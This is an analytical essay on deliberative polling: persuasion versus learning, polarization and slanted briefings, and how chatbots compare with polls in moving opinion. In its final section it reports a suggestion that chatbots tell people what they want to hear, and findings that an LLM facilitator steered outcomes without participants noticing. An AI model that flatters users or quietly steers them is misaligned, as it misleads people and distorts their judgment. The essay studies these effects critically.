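*The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) found no tendency for people who learned more to change their opinions more in an online deliberative poll held before the 2004 American primaries. We would expect that tendency if information is what changes opinions. The 264 participants in the analysis met in 15 groups for five one-hour discussions and could hear but not see each other. Coders read the transcripts and recorded how well each statement was justified and whether the speaker was answering a particular person or addressing the whole group. Of the 2,332 statements about the issues, 821 answered a particular person. About three-quarters of these gave a reasonably developed justification, compared with 41% of statements to the whole group.

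Receiving a justified statement from someone else predicted a change of opinion. On four issues, each such statement from someone more liberal was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction, on a five-point scale. Statements from more conservative people were associated with smaller shifts in the conservative direction, of 0.06 to 0.10 points, on three of the issues and had no clear effect on the fourth. Changes in participants' knowledge scores barely predicted changes in their opinions. Westwood concludes that persuasion between individuals, rather than learning, causes most changes of opinion.

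Some of this apparent persuasion may be regression to the mean. Someone who starts out very conservative has many people to her left in the group and few to her right, so most of the arguments she receives will come from people more liberal than she is. She is also likely to give a less conservative answer the second time even if nobody speaks to her, because people who start near an extreme tend to move toward the middle. Westwood controlled for party and for how far each person started from the middle of the group, but not for which side they started on. He also counted only justified statements, so the analysis can't show whether an unjustified remark to the same person would have worked just as well.

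The finding that knowledge had no effect is also open to doubt, because 24 of the 31 questions in the knowledge test asked whether particular candidates supported or opposed a policy. A participant can learn where a candidate stands on free trade without learning whether free trade eliminates jobs. Even with better questions, a gain in test scores is a poor guide to how much somebody has learned, as *Measuring Learning in Informative Processes* (Luskin, Helfer and Sood, 2016) explains.

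One argument is that the people who learn the most may show only a small gain in their quiz scores. People who already know a lot tend to learn more, because they have more to connect new facts to. But they also have little room to improve, because quiz writers choose fairly easy questions and they get most of them right at the start.

Suppose X is the amount a person knows, on a scale where 1 is the most that anyone in the public knows, and an event increases everyone's knowledge by half. Easy questions make scores rise quickly at first and then level off, as in this curve:

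quiz score = 2X − X²

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before → after | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.90 |
| True gain | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Quiz score before → after | 36% → 51% | 84% → 99% |
| Measured gain | 15 points | 15 points |

Ben learned three times as much as Ann, but their measured gains are the same. If Ben had started with slightly more knowledge, his measured gain would have been smaller than hers. Their final scores, however, put them in the right order. Luskin and colleagues simulated a million cases under a range of plausible assumptions and found that true learning had an average correlation of only 0.25 with measured gain, compared with 0.63 for the final score. When they reanalysed the 1994 Manchester poll and the Australian poll on becoming a republic, measured gain had a statistically significant effect on opinion change in only one of six tests, while the final score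 had a significant effect in five of the six.

This only partly supports the idea that learning matters. Final scores measure learning well in the simulations because Luskin and colleagues assume that people who know more at the start also learn more. But someone may have a high final score because they were well informed before the event. Such people may change their minds more for reasons other than learning, which is the same confounding that affects simulated informed opinion. The New Haven experiment is better evidence because it randomly assigned who discussed taxes first. Those people learned more about taxes and changed their views more, although the experiment can't show that the learning caused the change.

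### Does discussion push groups to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known argument that discussion distorts opinion. He holds that groups tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Neblo describes two causes: people in the minority conform to the majority, and the majority supplies most of the arguments. If nine members of a group of twelve favour a tax cut, three oppose it, and each gives a different reason, the group hears three times as many reasons for the cut as against it. Even a member who cares only about the quality of the arguments may then become keener on the cut.

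In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin and colleagues looked for this and two other effects in 21 deliberative polls. Their data consist of 2,601 pairs, each made up of one small group and one issue. Opinions run from 0 to 1. For each pair, let m₁ and m₂ be the group's average opinion before and after the poll, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the members' opinions are. The three effects are then:

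- homogenization = s₁ − s₂
- polarization = (m₂ − m₁) × S, where S is 1 if the group starts above 0.5 and −1 if it starts below
- domination = (m₂ − m₁) × R, where R is 1 if the group's advantaged members start above its average and −1 if they start below

A positive score means that members became more alike (homogenization), that the group moved towards the nearer extreme (polarization), or that it moved towards the view its advantaged members started with (domination). A negative score means the opposite. Suppose a group's average falls from 0.60 to 0.55, its standard deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.23, and its men started at 0.65. Homogenization is 0.02, because the standard deviation fell by that amount. Polarization is −0.05, because the group moved towards the middle, and domination by men is also −0.05, because the group moved away from where the men started.

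Across all the pairs, the effects were very small.

| Effect | Average |
|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 |
| Polarization | −0.022 |
| Domination by men | 0.008 |
| Domination by better-educated members | −0.013 |
| Domination by richer members | less than 0.0005 |
| Domination by members with all three advantages | −0.015 |

Members became more alike in 59.5% of the pairs. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4% of them, and towards their advantaged members in 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the kind of advantage. To show how small the polarization figure is, Luskin and colleagues imagine a group of 20 in which five people each move 0.1 towards the other side. That would give −0.025, slightly more than the actual average.

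These results are good evidence that deliberative polls don't usually push groups to extremes or towards the views of men, richer people or the better educated. Luskin and colleagues go further and infer that participants were mostly weighing the merits of the arguments. They reason that social pressure would produce all three effects strongly and often, whereas weighing the merits would produce each effect about as often as its opposite, which is what they found.

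That inference is weaker, partly because so many results would have fitted it. Luskin and colleagues expect weighing the merits to undo earlier distortions in people's opinions. Like-minded friends and partisan news push opinions apart, and inattention keeps them near the middle. If friends and news have slightly more influence than inattention, good deliberation should bring opinions slightly closer together. If inattention has more, it should move them slightly further apart. Nobody measured which influence was stronger, so a small effect in either direction would have supported the theory, and only a large one would have counted against it.

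People who answer carelessly would also produce weak patterns, since random changes mostly cancel out. Luskin and colleagues reply that opinions did change. The average group moved by 0.092 in one direction or the other, and the average person by 0.203. But if individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.25 and no overall direction, groups of about 15 people would move by about 0.05 on average by chance. More than half of the groups' movement could therefore be random, although probably not all of it.

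A deliberative poll may avoid conformity and polarization because it mixes people with different views and doesn't ask them to agree or vote in public. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of deliberation sometimes produce strong forms of both, and note that there is little systematic evidence yet on which design features prevent them.

Neblo's own study suggests that information may be one of them. He recruited 270 students from six universities in the American Midwest, in groups of five who already knew each other, and gave them no moderator or expert panel. Each group had to reach a decision on affirmative action, on gay people serving in the military, and on whether to replace progressive income tax with a flat tax. The students gave their own opinions about five weeks before and five weeks after the discussion.

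In Neblo's study, students with dominant personalities had much more influence than others on their group's decision about the flat tax, but no significant extra influence on affirmative action or military service. Members of racial minorities also had less influence than white students in the tax discussions, which were the worst informed. More than a third of the groups confused a flat tax with a simpler one. Neblo suggests that when people lack the knowledge to judge an argument, influence depends on irrelevant but socially powerful traits. His evidence includes only one badly informed topic, but if he is right, balanced briefings protect participants from domination as well as teaching them facts.

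Neblo also found that people followed those they respected. On affirmative action and military service, the later opinions of group members a student respected predicted the student's own later opinion at least as well as the student's earlier opinion did. Friendship and trust had no comparable effect. The link was stronger in groups with better discussions, which Neblo takes as a sign that students were listening to the arguments of people they respected rather than just copying their opinions. Some of the link may instead arise because members of the same group heard the same arguments and independently reached the same conclusion.

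### Do people move together or change places?

In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) set out to capture an important difference that measures of polarization can miss. Suppose four people rate a proposal from 0 to 10.

| | Before | After, if they move together | After, if they change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Bill | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Carla | 6 | 7 | 9 |
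| Dan | 8 | 9 | 7 |

The final ratings are 3, 5, 7 and 9 in both cases, so the average and the spread are the same. But in the first case everyone has drifted up by one point, and in the second Ana has overtaken Bill and Carla has overtaken Dan. Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling opinion mixing. They measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, τ (tau), which compares every pair of people:

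τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that reverse it) / all pairs

When the four people move together, τ is 1. When they change places, four of the six pairs keep their order and two reverse it, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

Goyal and colleagues applied this to two online polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The first, in 2022, covered bullying and safety in virtual worlds and included 6,342 people in 32 countries. The second was the 2023 forum on chatbots. In 2022, the median τ was 0.248 among participants and 0.296 in a control group that only answered the surveys. In 2023, the figures were 0.327 and 0.385. Participants reshuffled more than controls on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second.

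The effect is very consistent but small. A τ of 0.296 means that about 35% of pairs changed order in the control group, which had no briefing or discussion, compared with about 38% among participants. Most of the reshuffling therefore happens when people just answer the same question twice, and deliberation adds two or three pairs in every hundred.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra reshuffling reflects real reconsideration, since people who merely conformed would keep their order. This is true within a single group, but they calculated τ across all the participants in a poll, who had met in many separate groups. If a forceful speaker pulls one group up and another pulls a different group down, people in the two groups will change places in the overall order even if everyone conformed. Comparing participants only with members of their own group would rule this out.

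Opinions in the control groups also became less spread out on nearly every question, with the variance (the square of the standard deviation) typically falling by about 6% or 7%. Luskin and colleagues found homogenization of 0.013 in their small groups, which is a fall in variance of about 10% if the standard deviation starts at 0.245. Much of that fall might have happened without deliberation. Among the participants in the 2022 poll, opinions became more spread out on 39% of the questions, compared with only 9% in 2023. Deliberation can evidently lead to more agreement on some questions and less on others, which may help explain why a review of eighty papers, cited by Goyal and colleagues, found about as many reporting that deliberation increased polarization as that it reduced it.

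Goyal and colleagues studied what kind of argument changes opinions using a third poll, in which 617 people from 38 American colleges and other institutions discussed political and economic reforms in 2021. The language model GPT-4 rated 6,232 statements for justification and novelty, and a newer version scored each statement 0 if it opposed the proposal, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it supported it. Groups whose statements averaged one point higher in support moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10, after allowing for where they started. In those groups, people who had said nothing about the proposal moved 1.2 points further.

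Support had a stronger effect in groups that gave better justifications. When a group's average justification rating was one point higher on a five-point scale, the effect of support was about 2.1 points instead of 1.6. Novel arguments had no detectable extra effect. This fits the view that participants respond to reasons, but the model gave high ratings to statements that included "examples or anecdotes", so a vivid but misleading story could score as well as a representative example. Goyal and colleagues also had no control group for this poll and didn't randomly assign arguments to groups. Some people may have changed their minds after reading the briefing and then spoken in favour of the proposal, in which case the discussion would reflect the change rather than cause it.

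### Who chooses the facts and the options?

None of these tests would detect a slanted briefing. Suppose a booklet leaves out an important argument for a policy and lowers everyone's support by 0.1. A group that starts at 0.6 falls to 0.5 and counts as moderating, while one that starts at 0.4 falls to 0.3 and counts as polarizing. If a poll has equal numbers of each, average polarization is zero. Domination also averages zero if advantaged members start above their group's average as often as below it, and homogenization is zero because everyone has moved by the same amount. The results would look as if participants had weighed the merits, and they may in fact have reasoned carefully about the evidence they received.

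An advisory board drawn from opposing camps should catch one-sided claims, but Neblo points out that even balanced material contains assumptions about what the problem is and which solutions are possible. A booklet on crime might give equal space to longer and shorter sentences and never mention street lighting. Opponents who share an assumption are unlikely to notice it. Neblo reports that participants in another of his studies rejected the way the organisers had framed a policy problem and came up with a better solution than any they had been offered.

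The wording of the options can also affect the outcome. Neblo offered his students four positions on affirmative action, from "always illegitimate" to making it a priority to hire and promote minority candidates. Before the discussion, 113 of 270 students chose the first and 41 chose the third, which allowed race and gender to count as long as merit came first. Afterwards, 68 chose the first and 92 chose the third. But none of the 54 groups chose the fourth. In the recordings, students kept attacking quotas, and the fourth position was the only one that people could read as supporting quotas. If Neblo had worded that position differently, opinion might have moved further.

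This shift was in a liberal direction, although the students had no booklet or experts who could have slanted the discussion. The number who wanted to ban gay people from the military also fell, from 55 to 33. Opinion on taxes didn't move significantly overall. The evidence doesn't support a general lean to the left, though it covers only a handful of polls, mostly from Britain and the United States. The first two results fit such a lean, as does America in One Room, where participants moved left on every subject except the economy. But opinion in Manchester moved in both directions, and in the 2004 online poll Westwood found significant changes in average opinion on six of nine questions, with no consistent political direction.

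Deliberation may still favour opinions that people find easy to defend in front of strangers. Before Neblo's discussions, students who felt cold towards Black people were more likely to oppose affirmative action. Afterwards, this link was much weaker, mainly because the students with colder feelings had moved towards the rest. Theorists of deliberation hope for this because they think having to give reasons in public filters out prejudice. The students may instead have learned which views their friends disapproved of, but they gave their final answers in private, more than a month later, which makes this explanation less likely. By contrast, students with warm feelings towards gay people and students with cold feelings both became more moderate on whether gay people should serve in the military.

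If opinions shifted mostly in one political direction, that wouldn't prove that a poll was biased, because the public may have started out misinformed in the other direction. A mixed record wouldn't prove that every poll was fair either, because one slanted booklet could favour the left and the next the right. Organisers could test a particular briefing more directly by borrowing the New Haven design. Two advisory boards would each write a booklet and choose a panel of experts on the same issue, and organisers would randomly assign each group to one board's booklet and panel. If opinion moved to the same place in both halves, the choice of material probably made little difference. If the halves ended up far apart, nobody could treat either result as what the public would think with full information.

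## Do the two methods give the same answers?

In a simulation, what looks like the effect of knowledge may be the outlook of people who do well on quizzes. Participants in a deliberative poll may change their minds because of a skilled speaker or a one-sided booklet. Nobody can check either result against what people would think with full information, but researchers can compare the two. The methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to produce the same errors by chance.

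Suppose each method predicts, for 20 issues, whether more information would raise or lower support. If one method's predictions were coin flips, the two would agree on about 10 issues. They would agree on 16 or more less than 1% of the time, so that much agreement would suggest that the predictions share a pattern. That pattern might not be the effect of information. If each method moved opinion to the left on 80% of issues, for unrelated reasons, they would still agree on about 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

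Agreement between two methods is also better evidence than getting the same result twice from one of them. *Deliberation and Referendum Voting*, by Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues, mentions eight regional deliberative polls about electric utilities in Texas, which had remarkably similar results even though the booklets, experts and participants varied. This makes it less likely that one unusual speaker or booklet produced the result, but it can't rule out a fault in the design that all eight polls shared.

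### Both methods on the same people

*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) applied both methods to the same respondents and got broadly similar estimates, which Sturgis takes as some support for both methods. The data probably came from a British deliberative poll on political issues, which Sturgis had already analysed with regression models in his doctoral thesis, *Political attitudes* (2002). Both methods indicated that being politically informed strongly affects what individuals want across a range of prominent policy areas. Many of these effects cancelled out, so collective opinion usually moved only modestly, but it shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues.

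Using the same respondents lets researchers test the simulation's assumption about what uninformed people would think if they were informed, because some of them receive information in the deliberative poll and then give their opinions again. Suppose the model predicts that support for a tax among people with low quiz scores would rise from 40% to 55%. If 54% of them support it after the weekend, the assumption looks reasonable. If support stays at 40%, either the assumption is wrong or they learned too little over the weekend.

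Sturgis's comparison may still be the only one of its kind, so it matters what "broadly similar" means. When collective opinion changes only slightly, two estimates of informed opinion can be close to each other just because both are close to the original survey. The figures in this table are invented.

| Issue | Surveyed support | Simulated informed opinion | Support after a deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|---|
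| A | 20% | 23% | 18% |
| B | 40% | 38% | 44% |
| C | 60% | 64% | 57% |
| D | 80% | 78% | 83% |

The two estimates are never more than seven points apart, and their correlation across the four issues is 0.97. But the changes they imply go in opposite directions on every issue. To test whether the methods give the same effect of information, researchers have to compare the changes rather than the final percentages. The best evidence would come from the minority of issues on which opinion shifted substantially, since both methods are less likely to show a large shift in the same direction by chance.

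Even when the two methods show the same changes in the totals, they can differ on which opinions each person holds together. *A different take on the deliberative poll* points out that most analyses of these polls look at the overall answers to each question and pay little attention to how each person's opinions fit together. Suppose half the public wants lower taxes and half wants higher spending. These could be the same people, who would need to explain where the money will come from, or two opposing camps. A simulation that models each question separately can't show which, even if it matches a deliberative poll on both totals.

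### Evidence from different samples

Results from different samples allow a looser comparison. In both Althaus's simulations and America in One Room, opinion moved to the left on the environment and to the right on the economy or the scope of government. Support for remaining in the European Union rose in the Brexit simulation. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (2012) reports that participants in a three-day poll before the 2009 European elections became more pro-European, greener and more liberal on immigration than a control group.

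These matches are encouraging, but the studies took place years apart and asked different questions, and anyone who looks through enough results will find some that match. The European poll's researchers also tested five explanations for the changes, including gains in knowledge, and found none satisfactory. A simulation attributes the whole change to knowledge, so it could predict the direction correctly even if something else caused the change.

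Different methods seem to give different answers about genetics. In *Attitudes to biotechnology*, Sturgis, Cooper and Fife-Schaw (2005) used the regression method to estimate what British people would think about gene therapy, genetic data and genetic research if everyone knew as much as the best-informed members of the public. Their data came from the 2000 British Social Attitudes Survey and a 1999 Wellcome panel on gene therapy. They simulated two kinds of knowledge, of science in general and of modern genetics, a distinction much like the one between general political knowledge and policy-specific facts.

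Scientific knowledge appeared to play an important role in people's attitudes, but its effect depended on the application and on the person's social position. It didn't simply make attitudes more favourable, which counts against the "deficit model", the idea that people are wary of science because they don't know enough about it.

By contrast, an experiment on a closely related subject found little evidence that giving people information changed their attitudes. In *Public attitudes to genomic science*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and Fife-Schaw (2010) showed a random sample of the British public a short film about genomic science that was meant to be neutral. The results may differ because the regression results reflect other traits of people who know a lot about science, or because a short film teaches much less than years of interest in the subject. The lack of discussion may also have mattered,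 as it may have for the people in New Haven who had only received the booklet on taxes.

Less educated people who received the film were more likely to drop out of the study. If researchers compare only the people who remain, the group with more information is also better educated, despite random assignment. Deliberative polls take much more time than watching a film, so organisers need to check for the same problem.

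### Can a weekend make people informed?

Althaus doubts that a deliberative poll produces informed people. He thinks, and Ahlstrom-Vij agrees, that someone can spend a weekend surrounded by excellent information without becoming informed in the sense used in the simulations, because being informed, as he understands it, includes ways of thinking and background knowledge that take more than a couple of days to acquire. Ahlstrom-Vij raises the same problem for Claudio López-Guerra's proposed "enfranchisement lottery", in which randomly chosen citizens could vote only after taking part in a process designed to teach them about the options.

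Learning can be uneven, as it was in the 1999 Australian poll on becoming a republic. The average share of correct answers to four questions about the proposal and the existing system rose from 37% to 78% during the poll, but the average for four questions about politics more generally rose by only about six points. The share of participants who correctly said that the Labor Party was more in favour of a republic than the Liberal Party fell from 47% to 40%, probably because the panels included politicians from each party on both sides.

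These results support Althaus's description of what a weekend can teach. Whether the missing knowledge matters depends on the decision. An Australian could judge the proposal well without knowing who led the trade unions, which was one of the general questions. But background knowledge may have helped people judge whether a politician's prediction was plausible, which would fit Gilens's finding that new facts affected people with high general knowledge most.

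Organisers claim less for the method than Althaus implies. Luskin and colleagues hope to move participants "some modest distance" towards full information. The experts and moderators may also make up for some of what participants don't know, because a person who can't spot the weak point in an argument can hear an opponent explain it. Participants lose that help when the event ends, which may be one reason their opinions can change back.

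Althaus's argument is a problem for the simulations too. If becoming informed takes years, a person would probably change in other ways during that time. She might change jobs, join or leave a party, or make different friends. The simulation estimates the opinions she would hold if informed but keeps her other recorded traits fixed, so it may describe a combination of opinions and traits that hardly anyone would reach in practice.

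### What the simulations leave out

The opposite complaint is that nobody in a simulation hears an argument, answers an objection or reconsiders. The better-informed people whose opinions the model relies on may have reflected a lot, but they may also have spent years talking mostly to people who agreed with them. A simulation can't estimate how their opinions would change if they had to defend them to someone who disagreed.

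In the Australian poll, the share of participants who ranked a directly elected president first fell from 51.5% before the weekend to 20.5% by the end. Support for the referendum proposal, a president chosen by Parliament, rose from 21% to 64%, and support for keeping the existing system fell from 27.5% to 15.7%. Luskin and colleagues think many participants switched because they came to believe an election would make the presidency political. The share who wanted a president from outside politics also grew, from 53% to 88%.

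A simulation could have predicted this only if better-informed Australians had already made the same connection and changed their minds. If few had, raising everyone's quiz score in the simulation would still have left most people in favour of direct election. A deliberative poll can show how people respond to an argument they hadn't considered, but not whether they accepted it because it was good or because the other side answered it badly that weekend.

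### Different answers can both be right

The two methods also estimate what people would think under different conditions, since a simulation adds general political knowledge and a deliberative poll adds specific facts and discussion. Suppose these changes have the following effects on support for a policy.

| What people have gained | Support |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| General political knowledge | 56% |
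| Specific facts and discussion | 44% |

The simulation gives 56% and the deliberative poll gives 44%. Both are correct, but neither shows what people would think if they had gained everything in the table. If the effects add up, support would return to 50%. But if specific facts affect knowledgeable people twice as much, which Gilens's findings make conceivable, those facts would lower support by 12 points instead of six, from 56% to 44%.

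The same reasoning limits what we can conclude when the methods agree. Suppose current support is 50% and both methods give 56%. If they are detecting the same effect, fully informed support may be close to 56%. If general knowledge and discussion each raise support by six points for separate reasons, it could be 62%. Agreement is therefore better evidence about whether information raises or lowers support than about the level fully informed support would reach.

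The Australian data allow a rough combination of the two methods. Luskin and colleagues used a regression to predict the change in each participant's vote from their final knowledge, original vote and small group. Support for the proposal had risen to 73%, and people with better final scores had moved further towards it. The averages they report are consistent with a knowledge measure based on the four-question referendum quiz, scored from 0 to 1. If that is the measure, a perfect score for everyone would add about seven points, bringing estimated support to about 80%. This estimate depends on the doubtful assumption that low scorers would respond like high scorers if they learned more.

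In the actual referendum, 55% of Australians voted No. Luskin and colleagues conclude that the proposal would have passed if the whole electorate had learned and thought more about it. The size of the shift makes this plausible. But the No campaign might have changed its arguments for a better-informed electorate, so even a good estimate of informed opinion might not predict how an informed referendum would have gone.

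### Mistakes that both methods can share

Agreement is weakest as evidence when both methods have the same fault, which can happen if they use the same questionnaire. In Australia, 57% of participants initially approved of the referendum proposal, although only 21% ranked it first among the three options. A simulation of answers to the Yes-or-No question might have matched the deliberative poll's result perfectly without showing whether informed people would have preferred a kind of republic that wasn't on the ballot. The organisers learned this only because they also asked participants to rank the options.

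The two methods can also agree partly because they use the same sample. If people who dislike politics rarely accept invitations to deliberative polls, a simulation that uses only the participants will leave them out too. The two estimates could then be close because both describe the same unusual group.

Informed elites are a more difficult case because they influence both methods, though in different ways. The well-informed people in a survey have spent years listening to politicians, journalists and experts. Participants in a deliberative poll read a booklet that people from the same circles have checked, and then question some of them in person. Suppose politicians and experts on all sides wrongly believe that a new railway will be cheap, and this belief raises support by six points under either method. If true full-information support is 50% and each method also has a small error of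 its own, the simulation might give 57% and the deliberative poll 55%. The two results are only two points apart, but their average is six points too high. A harder quiz or a longer weekend would not correct this if the only experts available shared the belief, and people might not discover the mistake until they had to pay for the railway.

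## Does talking with an AI move people as a deliberative poll does?

A deliberative poll is expensive and usually informs only a few hundred people. Talking to a chatbot costs very little, so if it changed opinions in the same way, researchers could estimate informed opinion on far more questions. But a chatbot learns from text by many of the same politicians, journalists and experts who influence simulations and deliberative polls, so it may share their mistakes.

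AI can help people form opinions by moderating a discussion, drafting a statement that a group might accept, or informing one person directly. People still hear from each other in the first two cases, but in the third a chatbot replaces the other participants.

### Moderating a discussion

Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots used an online platform built at Stanford, with software instead of human moderators. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people joined discussions on the platform between 2018 and 2025. It also describes a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted similarly in all three settings, which makes it less likely that human moderators cause the changes in deliberative polls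 by steering their groups.

A language model that joins the conversation can steer people, whereas software that only manages a queue has little chance to. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people discussed by text how to divide real money among charities, with $7,200 at stake. A language model facilitator did not significantly improve consensus, but participants preferred having one, mainly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. Participants also trusted the process more in the same conditions where the facilitator pushed the outcome in a particular direction. Organisers therefore can't rely on participants to notice when an AI moderator influences them.

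What the AI contributes may also matter. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus or Diversity?*, compared an AI that looked for common ground with one that raised arguments nobody in the group had made. Fewer people moved further in their group's original direction when the AI raised new arguments. This is weak evidence, because the experiment involved only 16 Dutch students. But two larger preregistered trials in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a similar tool widened the range of arguments, even when people knew it was an AI. A deliberative poll could use such a tool to raise options that its briefing booklet had left out, such as street lighting in a discussion of crime.

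### Drafting a statement

The best-known system for drafting statements is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
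3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the winner.
5. Members criticise the statement, and the system uses their comments to draft a new one.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part in the 2023 experiments. More than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators (*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, 2026), and groups were less divided afterwards.

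However, none of these five steps gives people new facts. If everyone in a group believes that foreign aid takes a quarter of the budget, a good mediator could help them agree to cut it. The statement would reflect what they could accept given their existing beliefs, which may be far from what they would want if they were fully informed.

Critics have since questioned whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes a 2025 argument by Volpe that Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, didn't think deliberation should be organised around consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the system, including through the choice of what it optimises and how it combines preferences. A deliberative poll that used AI might also recruit too few AI sceptics. A separate experiment covered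 in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* found that people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

More recently, Li, Qian and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT tried using AI before the discussion instead (*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 2026). They gave 1,173 Americans a short briefing on a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Participants then spent seven minutes answering a chatbot's questions about their views, writing alone about their views, or watching an unrelated video. The researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral and help people examine their own reasoning. Afterwards, participants discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

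A language model scored the transcripts for discussion quality, and groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video. But opinions changed by almost the same amount overall, by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot, 0.76 after writing and 0.79 after the video. The direction of change didn't differ either. The chatbot seems mainly to have made people reconsider earlier. Their opinions moved more than the video group's before the discussion (0.42 points against 0.24) and less during it (0.55 against 0.70).

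### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

A chatbot that discusses the policy itself has more opportunity to change people's final opinions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the influence of such chatbots with that of four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The study used 29 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting and energy from three America in One Room events, and 36 proposals on how chatbots should behave from the American part of Meta's 2023 forum.

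The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each person to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, had a text conversation with the model, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss their topic, and the rest, a control group, to discuss travel. In the policy conversations, the model's only instruction was not to reveal its name or maker, because the researchers wanted to measure its usual influence.

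About 44% of people who discussed a policy topic said the conversation changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on American politics and 1.30 on chatbots. These averages measure gross change, so they include some random variation in people's answers.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift after AI conversations with the average shift in the original poll. The two were positively associated for proposals about American politics (p = 0.02) and about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), so discussing the topic probably caused it, rather than using a chatbot or answering the same questions twice. The association also held when the researchers split people by party or by starting opinion.

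This is good evidence that the conversations and the polls had something in common, but a correlation can miss important differences. Suppose a poll changes average support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points. A chatbot that changes it by −0.5, 0 and +0.5 correlates perfectly with the poll. So does one that changes it by +0.1, +0.6 and +1.1, even though it raises support for a proposal that the poll made less popular. A chatbot that pushed people towards supporting every proposal could therefore still correlate highly with the poll, and researchers would have to look at the individual shifts to notice.

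The AI conversations also failed to bring people closer together.

| Change on the 0–10 scale | After AI conversations | In the deliberative polls |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | +0.11 on American politics, +0.10 on chatbots | −0.13 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and Republican | +0.03 | −0.31 |

The spread increased by a statistically significant amount, but the difference from the control group was just short of significance (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused the increase. The gap between the parties narrowed significantly in the polls (p = 0.02) but hardly changed after the AI conversations (p = 0.71).

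The six models had similar effects, which Hewitt and colleagues find encouraging. The models differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, which could easily happen by chance in 12 tests. But each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people, too few to detect modest differences. Newer models have since replaced these six, so finding out whether the results still hold would require repeating the study.

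### Why didn't people move closer together?

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this. Consistent with this, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that people changed their opinions more after talking to a chatbot that opposed them than after talking to one that agreed with them, although they trusted the opposing chatbot less. If ordinary chatbots mostly agree with people, they will do little to move supporters and opponents towards each other.

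Private conversations could have the same result without any flattery. Someone who dislikes a wealth tax may ask how people would avoid it, while someone who likes it may ask how much it would raise. A chatbot could answer both accurately and leave them further apart. In a deliberative poll, they might sit at the same table and hear both answers.

The experiment by Li and colleagues supports this second explanation. In every condition, the distance between the most extreme members of a group shrank once people talked to each other. It fell by 0.37 points among those who watched the video and by 0.56 among those who used the chatbot. Regression to the mean may explain some of this. But until the discussion began, people who had only written about their views by themselves held slightly more extreme opinions than the video group.

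A chatbot can also bring people's policy opinions closer together without making them respect each other more. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration and on teachers expressing political views in class. People moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the other side, but did not consistently become more willing to see opposing views as reasonable. At America in One Room in 2019, by contrast, Democrats and Republicans felt much warmer towards each other after a weekend together.

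### Does resembling a deliberative poll make AI influence good?

Hewitt and colleagues want a standard for AI influence that people can accept even if they disagree about politics. A conservative and a socialist may never agree on which way a chatbot should move opinion on taxes, but they might agree on a fair process for changing people's minds. The researchers propose deliberative polling as that process. If a chatbot moves opinion as the polls do, they take this as initial evidence that its influence is beneficial.

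Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in their blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that this argument assumes opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of information, reflection and discussion. The New Haven experiment gives only partial support to that assumption, and the usual tests can't detect a slanted booklet. A chatbot trained on similar sources might reproduce the slant and do well on the benchmark because of it.

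They also assume that another random sample would have changed its mind in roughly the same way. The eight Texas polls had similar results, which gives this assumption some support. But the benchmark uses opinions from the end of each event, and most of the shifts at the 2019 America in One Room poll later faded.

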